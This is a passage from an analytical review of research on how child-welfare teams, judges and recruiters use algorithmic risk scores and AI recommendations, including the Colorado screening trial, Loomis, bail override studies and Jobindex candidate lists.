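They also had not planned how to combine the six counts, though other ways of combining them give similar results. They specified the hospital measures in detail in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments. The entry lists repeat reports and removals among the primary outcomes, and the score had no detectable effect on either. Grimon and Mills reply that repeat reports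 depend partly on who is watching a family, and that the trial was too small to detect even large changes in removals. Both points are fair, but the case for a benefit still rests mainly on hospital data.

Two checks support that data. Total hospital visits did not fall, so families were probably not avoiding hospitals. And when a team tried to open a score but the tool failed to show one, the children fared about the same as those in the control group.

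### Black children and other group gaps

When teams could not see the score, they investigated Black children 19 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. The gap was widest among children with below-median scores. Grimon and Mills report it as 60 points in their text, but their regression gives 43. When teams could see the score, this gap fell to about 2 points. Teams seem to have investigated many Black children whose history gave little cause for concern, and to have done so much less often once they saw a low score.

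This result would be important if it held up in a larger trial. Only 170 children in the sample, just under 4%, were recorded as Black, and some comparisons involve as few as 23 of those children. Another 29% of children had no recorded race, and the main analysis counts them as white. When Grimon and Mills filled in race from hospital records, the estimated reduction in the gap fell from 40 points to 22 and was no longer statistically significant. Their preregistered analysis does not give a significant result either. They found no sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm because of fewer investigations, but with so few children they could easily have missed such an effect.

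In the control group, Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families also suffered more harm than others. Access to the score narrowed these gaps by an estimated 55% to 82%, without raising harm in the groups that had less of it. None of the changes is statistically significant at conventional levels (p-values range from 0.10 to 0.55). An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, but this was due to a software error.

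Grimon and Mills add a Bayesian calculation that starts by assuming the score might have widened or narrowed each gap by up to 200%, with every value equally likely. They conclude that the gaps by ethnicity, sex and income probably did not widen. But this starting assumption adds almost no information, so the calculation mostly restates the original estimates. Narrowing is more likely than widening for those three gaps, but it remains unclear which is more likely for Black children.

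### How the score helped teams that did not follow it

An evaluator who judged these teams by how closely they followed the score would have concluded that it did nothing. They investigated high and low scorers at about the same rate, with or without the tool. (An earlier draft reported a slight shift away from high scorers, but that came from including 544 children whose teams never used it.)

Having the score changed which children teams chose to investigate among those with the same score. Because of random assignment, the two groups of children faced similar danger at the start. Yet among the children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score. None of these children were investigated, so teams with the score were probably better at recognising who was safe. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but another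 result supports the same explanation. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries in 6% of the children they visited from the control group and in about 11% of those from the group whose teams had the score.

A high score is also a poor reason for a visit if the visit would achieve little. Among children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year. The model estimates only how likely a child is to be removed from home, so the team has to judge whether another investigation would help.

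Grimon and Mills propose that the score freed the teams' time and attention for the new allegation and for what had changed at home, because it summarised a long family history that takes effort to piece together. They looked for evidence of this in the teams' notes. They used a language model to sort the notes into 131 topics, and a second model to predict from those topics whether a team had access to the score. The predictions were only slightly better than guessing. In a word count, mentions of siblings or custody rose from 59% of cases to 63%, and words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%.

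These are small shifts in word lists that the researchers chose themselves. A screen that shows a score for every child may also prompt a note-taker to mention siblings, whatever the team is thinking about. Better support comes from the kinds of cases that benefited. Harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in cases where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", but did not fall in the rest. The same pattern held for long discussions and for children with a recent hospital visit. Even so, Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have worked as a reminder to consider the family's history.

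The Douglas County trial was less encouraging. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues studied transcripts covering 207 reports there, some discussed with a score and some without, and found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. When teams saw the score may explain part of the difference between the counties. Douglas County's teams were told to open it after reaching an initial view. In the larger county, teams saw it after hearing the allegation but before their discussion, so it could influence what they talked about. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, it complicates the common advice that reviewers should make up their minds before they see a machine's answer.

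When the trial ended, supervisors still described the score as a summary of history that left out other aspects of a child's future risk. Seeing it early apparently had not led staff to mistake it for a fact about the family. This evidence comes from conversations with the researchers, but it fits the teams' willingness to leave high scorers alone.

### Estimating what the score would have done alone

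Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the score did better than either people or the algorithm alone. The comparison with people alone comes directly from random assignment, but the comparison with the algorithm alone is an estimate, because state law did not allow the county to decide cases by score alone. The county must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score, and it cannot investigate a high-scoring family if the new allegation would not count as abuse or neglect.

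One of their methods resolves uncertainty in the algorithm's favour. For the control group, they supposed that the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, then worked out each child's harm under that rule as follows.

| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Recorded harm | Recorded harm, assuming the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
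| Team did not investigate | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit | Recorded harm |

The formula for the bottom-left cell is max(y − R, H), where y is the child's recorded harm, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation and H is the lowest possible harm (no relevant hospital visits). A child with recorded harm of 0.8 and an assumed benefit of 0.5 would count as 0.3. Since nobody knows the true benefit, Grimon and Mills tried a range of values for R.

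For any benefit below one standard deviation, teams with the score did slightly better than the rule, but the difference was well within the margin of error. For larger benefits the two were about equal. A draw is a respectable result against a rule that has been given favourable assumptions. In particular, the top-right cell assumes that the teams' own choices of whom to visit protected nobody, which is hard to square with the explanation that better choices reduced harm. (If some investigations do harm, though, skipping them would help, and the assumption is less generous than it looks.)

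The rule is also a weak comparison because its score ignores the new allegation. Outperforming it does not show that people would outperform a model that used the report. Grimon and Mills also consider a hypothetical rule based on knowledge of each child's future, which would outperform the teams if an investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation.

Their other method tests whether teams should have relied on the score a little more, for example through a default like Allegheny's. If teams were wrongly passing over high-scoring children, those children should have come to harm later. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1 (p = 0.07 for the difference). So a default might have helped teams that had no score, but most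 of that potential gain disappeared once teams could see the score and decide for themselves. The method provides little evidence about handing every decision to the score.

Comparing investigation rates requires fewer assumptions because it doesn't involve estimating harm. A rule of investigating the top 30% by score would have produced wider gaps for Hispanic and low-income children than unaided staff did. Teams with the score had smaller gaps than the rule in all four comparisons, by race, ethnicity, sex and income, though some of the estimates are imprecise. As in Allegheny, a smaller gap than the algorithm's is weak evidence of good judgement by itself, but here the hospital results suggest that the teams were also choosing well.

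### Would it work elsewhere?

Grimon and Mills credit three features of the design. Staff knew they had information that the model lacked, above all the new allegation. They discussed each case as a group. The tool was also simple, with inputs that staff understood, although it did not explain individual scores. The researchers cite pooled evidence on human–AI teams for the first feature, but they did not vary any of the three in the trial. Most teams had four to six members, and the reduction in harm did not differ detectably with team size. Larger teams narrowed some group gaps more, but the county had not assigned team sizes at random.

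*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another randomised trial, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later maltreatment reports fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities widened. The supervisors thus acted more on high scores, which the Colorado teams had not done, so although both trials support giving staff a score, they differ on how it helps.

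The benefit may also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a western US county where morning teams could see a score and afternoon teams could not. Seeing the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families, but the effect weakened over time. The county did not assign families to sessions at random, so this is weaker evidence than a trial. Haim and Vaithianathan also calculate that a rule based on the score would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did. The Colorado teams would probably have done poorly on that measure too, because their decisions bore almost no relation to a score that predicts removal. Yet the children whose teams could see the score had fewer injuries.

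## Judges and risk scores in bail and sentencing

Courts in much of the United States give judges a risk score before they decide on bail or a sentence, and leave them free to disregard it. Child-welfare agencies chose to give their staff the same freedom, but in criminal courts it is also part of the legal justification for using scores. In studies of overrides, however, most judges predicted misconduct less well than the score, and in several places their overrides widened racial gaps.

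### How a score reaches a judge

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes how this works in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. Both come from a points system that uses facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. The report also recommends release or detention, and it always recommends detention for defendants with the highest score for new arrests, about 16% of cases.

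The same report contains information the algorithm does not use, including the defendant's race and address, details of the charges and any concerns noted by a pretrial officer. Human review mostly consists of reading this report, because judges generally decide from it before the hearing. The hearing usually lasts less than five minutes, with the defendant on video from the jail. Judges may override the recommendation for any reason, and they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

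At sentencing, judges usually receive the score with a presentence report on the offender's background. In Wisconsin the score comes from COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica analysed, and appears as three bars on a scale of 1 to 10, for pretrial risk, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so an override is a competing prediction that researchers can check. Sentencing judges must weigh the gravity of the crime and the offender's character as well as risk, so a judge who departs from a score may accept the prediction but think that the person deserves more or less punishment.

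### What the court decided in Loomis

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

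Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process. He objected that he could not check it because its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, that it described groups rather than him, and that it took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers about his record that went into the score and could argue that the result was wrong. It accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, but held that a judge who weighs the score with other information still gives an individual sentence. It also held that using sex made the predictions more accurate.

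The second answer depends on the judge's willingness to depart from the score. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. The court also barred judges from using the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and from treating it as the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe. Judges must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful but can't tell how much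 to discount a particular score.

Knowing the size of the racial disparity would not fully solve that problem. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, a finding that Northpointe disputed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, explain that a tool cannot in general give its ratings the same predictive value for two groups and also make the same rates of error for both. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, t the share of those reoffenders whom the tool flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags is

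f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If a risk tool labels 60% of reoffenders in each of two racial groups as high risk, and 60% of the people it labels high risk in each group reoffend, its false positive rates will still differ when the groups reoffend at different rates. It will label 40% of non-reoffenders as high risk in a group where half reoffend, and about 27% in a group where 40% do. A judge who treats equal scores alike leaves that gap in place. To close it without better information about individuals, she would have to treat equal scores differently by race, and defendants have a right not to be sentenced on the basis of race. The gap also depends on recorded reoffending, which partly reflects where police make arrests.

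### Can a score be useful without deciding anything?

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge later said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. But courts have a reason to use the score in sentencing only if it would change some sentences, and in those cases the other factors alone would have led to a different result.

The court makes this difficulty worse by letting judges use a low score to help divert someone bound for prison to an alternative, while barring them from using a score to determine whether someone is imprisoned. If two offenders differ only in their scores and the judge diverts the one with the lower score, it is hard to deny that the score determined who went to prison.

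The best defence distinguishes a factor that influences a sentence from one that would justify it alone. In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS, weighing it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, in the sense of depending on it. The facts of a case often support a range of sentences, so a score could move a judge within that range without being enough to justify any of them. Judges already use other information, such as an offender's remorse, this way.

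This answer is coherent, but it makes the safeguard easy to satisfy. In most serious cases, the charge or the criminal record will support the sentence, whatever part the score played. An appeal court also has to trust the judge's account of what the sentence would have been without the score. People are unreliable at giving such accounts. For example, the doctors who rated advice poorly because of its AI label were still influenced by it without realising.

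Justice Abrahamson, who also concurred, wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, over her dissent.

No one can rerun Loomis's hearing without the score, but researchers can estimate how scores and recommendations change decisions across many cases.

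### Recommendations in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions, according to The Intercept (2020). From that June, judges also received a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants below a certain score. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared decisions above and below the cut-off, before and after the change. The recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

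McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?*, a Minneapolis Fed article on the study, that those judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions did not. New information about risk therefore does not fully explain the change. Albright suggests that judges face less blame for mistakes when they follow a recommendation, such as when they release someone on official advice and that person commits a crime.

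Political pressure can also push judges towards detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. How closely judges follow a score may therefore depend on who will be blamed for the outcome, as well as on whether they believe the score.

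In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommended lenient default more often for Black defendants with moderate risk scores than for similar white defendants. These overrides made the racial gap wider than it would have been if judges had followed the default.

Virginia has used a risk score in sentencing since 2003 to try to keep more low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But the study detected no fall in incarceration and no gain in public safety. The score's influence on judges also seems to have declined over time.

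Overrides explain part of the disappointing result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a simulation in which Virginia's judges always followed the recommendations. Sentences became shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. To estimate that increase, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that the people judges had imprisoned would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had noticed real signs of danger in those they imprisoned, the increase would be larger.

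The 2019 draft of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reported that Virginia judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants, so their overrides also disadvantaged Black defendants with similar recommendations. The draft found racial disparities in the score too, so following it more closely would not necessarily have narrowed the overall gap. In a passage quoted by The Washington Informer, the researchers conclude that the tool failed to reduce racial disparities.

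Some departures from Virginia's score reflected neither error nor prejudice. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants tended to get high scores, but judges often treated them more leniently than those scores implied. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less blameworthy than a 40-year-old can accept the prediction and still give the younger defendant a shorter sentence. Requiring judges to follow the score would have removed this leniency along with the racial bias.

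### Which judges' overrides beat the algorithm

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues describes good and bad overrides in the most detail. It covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The outcome it measures is misconduct, defined as a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

A simple comparison of misconduct rates would confuse skill with strictness, since a judge who releases only the safest defendants should see less misconduct. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is the 80% with the lowest scores. The measure is

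Δ = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released.

A positive Δ means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. Δ would be zero for a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release more or fewer of them.

The second term is difficult to estimate because some defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, where they could not miss court or commit a new offence outside. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, and the researchers used this to estimate the term. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the defendants they released closely resembled the whole group. For each score level, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate. They then extended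 the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had been released.

About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than random selection, though that figure has a wide margin of error. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The judges detained 17% of defendants, and 15.9% of those they released missed court or were arrested again. If they had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. On these figures, the people the judges detained were on average less risky than those they released.

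The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and used the information it had in much the same way. The difference seems to come from how the two groups used information the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither strongly predicted misconduct. They were also more likely to release people about whom the pretrial officer had noted aggravating factors, even though those factors did predict misconduct.

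Weaker judges also imposed money bail 9.9 percentage points more often than stronger judges at the same level of risk, even though their reports contained no information about what a defendant could afford. Stronger judges more often required supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

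A further test measured how judges' release rates changed after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person. Yet weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while stronger judges' rates did not change detectably. Across all judges, the release rate for non-white defendants fell by about 10 percentage points.

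Angelova and colleagues measured racial gaps by estimating differences in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm, so most judges' overrides did not narrow the gap. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so judges in this court did not generally have to give up accuracy to treat people more equally. Even the more accurate judges' overrides did not eliminate the disparity.

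New arrests are a questionable measure of defendants' behaviour because they also depend on policing, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. The findings also held across racial groups and types of charge, which makes it less likely that judges deliberately accepted more risk for some defendants. Still, "the same potential for misconduct" means the same potential for recorded misconduct.

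### A randomised trial with no clear effect

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial score based on nine factors. Imai and colleagues tested it in the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessment in judicial decisions, giving judges the score in a randomly chosen set of cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and decisions made with the score matched its recommendation about 70% of the time. The rates of decisions that were too harsh or too lenient, judged by later reoffending, did not differ significantly between cases with and without the score, either overall or by race and sex. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the score and judges' overrides together widened or narrowed racial gaps.

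A modest effect is still possible. If the cases were split evenly and about 30% had the outcome, the 95% margin of error would be roughly four percentage points, and wider for Black defendants alone.

The design could also have hidden an effect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes the trial as involving a single judge, who decided cases both with and without the score. A judge who learns from the PSA to worry less about a minor old conviction may do the same in a later case without a score. The two groups of decisions would then look alike even if the tool had changed both. Imai and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none, but they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect them.

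Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same trial to compare the PSA's recommendations with the judge's unaided decisions. The recommendations were less accurate and produced more false alarms, largely because they called for cash bail too often. This result may not contradict the mid-Atlantic study, which made a different comparison. Angelova and colleagues matched the algorithm's release rate to each judge's, which tests only how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including how strict they were. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. The trial also had only one judge, so it cannot show how the PSA would compare with a typical judge.

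Other field evidence is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small falls in incarceration and reoffending after courts or agencies adopted risk tools, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. A separate review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, but it also reported a shortage of good studies.

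### Experiments with lay people

Green and Chen's experiments, published in 2019, were an early test of whether people respond to the same kind of score differently depending on a defendant's race. Participants predicted what defendants would do, some with the help of a score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, those who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. The score reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants, but it influenced predictions about high-risk defendants unequally by race. Such experiments leave out the pressures and messy case files of a real court, though the Kentucky and Virginia studies also found unequal responses among judges.

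If people use scores unequally, warning them about bias when they make a decision might help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 non-experts in the United States, half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. The participants read profiles based on the COMPAS data and decided whether to grant parole. The researchers had balanced the profiles so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending.

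Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The chart showed which group the bias favoured, how large it was and how much each input contributed. Instead of using a real model, the researchers created recommendations that were right exactly half the time and generated the bias figures at random.

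Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. But the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points when participants decided alone to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that explaining the AI's bias made people's decisions fairer.

A simpler explanation is that participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition: 8 alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction, so random mistakes could not cancel out across participants. An unprejudiced person who judges four Black and four white candidates will often get, for example, three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. These chance gaps tend to shrink as people make more decisions. The last row of the table gives the average gap to expect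 from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Reported racial gap in accuracy (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected by chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance alone would produce about 13 points of the reported 15.5-point fall, and in every condition the reported gap was no larger than the one expected by chance. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of questions, but that is difficult to reconcile with this calculation. The other measures of fairness have a similar problem because they also compare small groups of decisions. The experiment doesn't settle whether bias charts help, but participants rated the version with the chart as the hardest to use.

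### The case for limiting discretion

The strongest argument for giving judges less discretion is the evidence that they use it unequally. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from judges treating defendants with the same risk of misconduct differently. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination (using race as a guide to risk). Letting judges override risk scores can reintroduce this unequal treatment. Kentucky's judges used overrides more harshly against Black defendants, and most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not use them to narrow racial gaps.

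Following an algorithm could also bring large gains. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm making bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. The judges in that study released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. An algorithm at least applies the same rule to everyone, and if the rule is unfair, its owners can correct it once for all future cases, which is much easier than correcting 62 judges. Allegheny's default for high-scoring families also supports following an algorithm, since racial gaps shrank most where screeners had the least freedom.

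Some judges have useful information that the model lacks. If a judge can tell that a defendant keeps missing court because of an untreated addiction, a treatment order may work better than jail or unconditional release. A rule that bound every judge to the algorithm would have made the best 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city less accurate and probably less fair.

Ideally, a court would give these judges more freedom than the others, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best ones reliably. Skill does seem to last, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But override rates and years of experience did not predict it. Previous work in law enforcement was the only background characteristic that did, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the stronger group. Angelova and colleagues suggest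 teaching judges which extra facts are worth attention, and constraining the least skilled where teaching fails, but they did not test either policy.

Courts could also limit only the overrides with the worst record. The evidence is more troubling for overrides that detain people than for overrides that release them. In the mid-Atlantic city, releasing everyone would apparently have led to a lower rate of misconduct than the judges' choices did, and in Kentucky the harsh overrides fell more heavily on Black defendants. A court could require a specific written reason, or a second judge's approval, before a judge detains someone whom the tool recommends releasing. Judges could still act on real signs of danger, and they could still be more lenient than the score.

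Sentencing leaves less room for such limits. A bail judge in that city has one legal aim, which the score roughly measures, while a sentencing judge must also decide what the offender deserves. In Wisconsin, a rule requiring judges to follow COMPAS would also conflict with Loomis, which allows them to use the score only if they remain free to disagree with it.

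## Recruiters working with AI candidate lists

A recruiter who dislikes an AI's list of candidates can often look for others, whereas a judge has to decide about whichever defendant the court assigns. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters who checked such a list and then ran their own searches contacted men and women more equally than the AI would have done alone. In an American experiment, participants who could choose only from the candidates they were shown closely reproduced the AI's racial bias. Despite these different results, people who chose from a biased list did no better than people who had no list in either setting.

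### How Jobindex recruiters use the list

When Jobindex takes on a vacancy, one of its recruiters searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts 15 to 25 potential candidates. In 2023 the company added a recommender that compares the text of the job advertisement with each CV and lists the 100 best matches. Recruiters see this list first, but they can skip it and use an ordinary keyword search instead.

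Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared the candidates who emerged from each way of working. They analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months from April 2023. Recruiters checked the list for 63% of these jobs and skipped it for the rest. (Kaya works for Jobindex, and only he had access to the data.)

Jobindex trained the recommender on candidates' replies to earlier approaches from recruiters. The labels record whether a candidate welcomed an approach, not whether they could do the job, and exist only for people recruiters had chosen to contact. Until September 2021, recruiters could see names and photos in the search results. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model learned some of its preference for men from that period. Jobindex now hides candidates' names, photos, gender and dates of birth in recruiters' searches.

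The study's measure of fairness is the rate at which women are selected divided by the rate for men:

ratio = P(Ŷ=1 | A=woman) / P(Ŷ=1 | A=man).

Here Ŷ=1 means the recruiter or the AI selected the candidate, and both rates are shares of the CVs available that month. A ratio of 1 is parity. If 10,000 women and 10,000 men have CVs online and recruiters contact 1,000 of the men, a ratio of 0.8 means they contact 800 women.

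| How candidates were selected | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI list, with no review | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The first row is a hypothetical case in which Jobindex automatically contacts the highest-ranked candidates for each job, in the same numbers as recruiters did.

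For the jobs where recruiters checked the list, their review raised the ratio from 0.710 among the top candidates on the list to 0.791 among those they chose from it. That is still slightly below the 0.813 for recruiters who never looked at the list. The overall ratio of 0.854 depends on the searches recruiters ran afterwards, which supplied about three-quarters of the contacts, judging from how the two ratios average out. An employer that adopted the list but gave its recruiters no time or means to search further would have no reason to expect the same result.

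When recruiters skipped the AI's list and ran their own searches, the candidates who appeared on their screens had a ratio of 0.687, about as unequal as the AI's top choices. The ratio rose to 0.813 only when recruiters decided whom to contact. Kaya and Bogers attribute this rise to closer attention and suggest that recruiters may be aiming for diversity, perhaps unconsciously. Since the search results hide gender, recruiters may instead have valued kinds of experience that both the keyword search and the model underrate.

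More equal selection did not appear to reduce candidates' interest. Jobs with a higher ratio had a very slightly higher share of positive replies.

### The jobs recruiters chose to check

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of people and AI is "more than the sum of its parts". The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because recruiters chose which jobs to check the list for, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy looked. If they tended to check it for jobs that suited more of the women in the database, the ratio would be higher for those jobs even if the list contributed nothing.

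Jobindex generated a list for every job, whether or not anyone read it, so the AI's own choices can be used to test this. The top of the list had a ratio of 0.710 for checked jobs and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for skipped jobs. The checked jobs were therefore about 0.03 ahead before any recruiter acted. The ratio for recruiters' contacts differed by 0.041 between checked and skipped jobs. The same calculation with all 100 recommended candidates puts the checked jobs about 0.046 ahead, which is more than the difference in contacts. These are rough estimates from averages, but they suggest that the choice of jobs could explain most or all of the apparent benefit of checking the list.

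The ratio of 0.876 for later searches is also inflated. A recruiter who has already taken several obvious matches from a list dominated by men will not find those men again, so the women she would have found anyway make up a larger share of the later group. The combined figure of 0.854 avoids this distortion and is a better guide to what checking the list achieves.

The finding that recruiters improved the list itself is more secure, because it compares the list and the recruiters' selections for the same jobs.

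The ratio also does not account for who is qualified. It compares contacts with all available CVs, so a portal with many vacancies for electricians would score below 1 even if its recruiters were impartial. But the mix of jobs does not seem to fully explain the result. Kaya and Bogers also calculated ratios within 87 occupational categories, and men were more likely to be contacted in 85% of them. In childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, the ratio was 0.73. Women were more likely to be contacted in a few categories, including hairdressing (3.19) and executive management (1.39). These figures do not separate jobs where recruiters checked the list from jobs where they skipped it.

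The candidate's gender was self-reported for about 41% of CVs, inferred from a first name for 36%, and unknown for the rest. The main patterns held when Kaya and Bogers used only the self-reported data. A bigger gap in the evidence is that Jobindex does not learn whom employers hire. Even if recruiters contacted a more equal mix of candidates, employers could undo that at the interview.

Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio between jobs. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study, by contrast, differed a good deal in how well and how fairly they used the same score. Kaya and Bogers suggest that Jobindex's recruiters differed little because they shared a search engine. If so, changing the search tool would probably do more for equality than retraining or replacing particular recruiters.

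### Choosing from a racially biased list

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of self-selected jobs by assigning recommendations at random. The researchers recruited 575 people online in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, and 528 of them gave usable data. Half the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

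In each round, a participant saw five CVs from men and had four minutes to choose three for interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified, while the fifth was plainly unsuitable. The researchers dropped rounds in which a participant chose the fifth candidate. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student association, signalled each candidate's race.

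Participants did the first round without AI. In the next three, they saw simulated AI recommendations with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias. For moderate bias, the researchers used the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates, or reversed those rates to favour the other candidates. For severe bias, the simulated AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

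Participants filled three places from four suitable candidates, so they had to choose more people from one group. The table shows how often they chose more white candidates for the well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
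| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its severe bias only a little. The results for poorly paid jobs were similar. Without AI, people had treated the groups about equally, so the biased recommendations in this experiment created a disparity that the reviewers would not have produced themselves.

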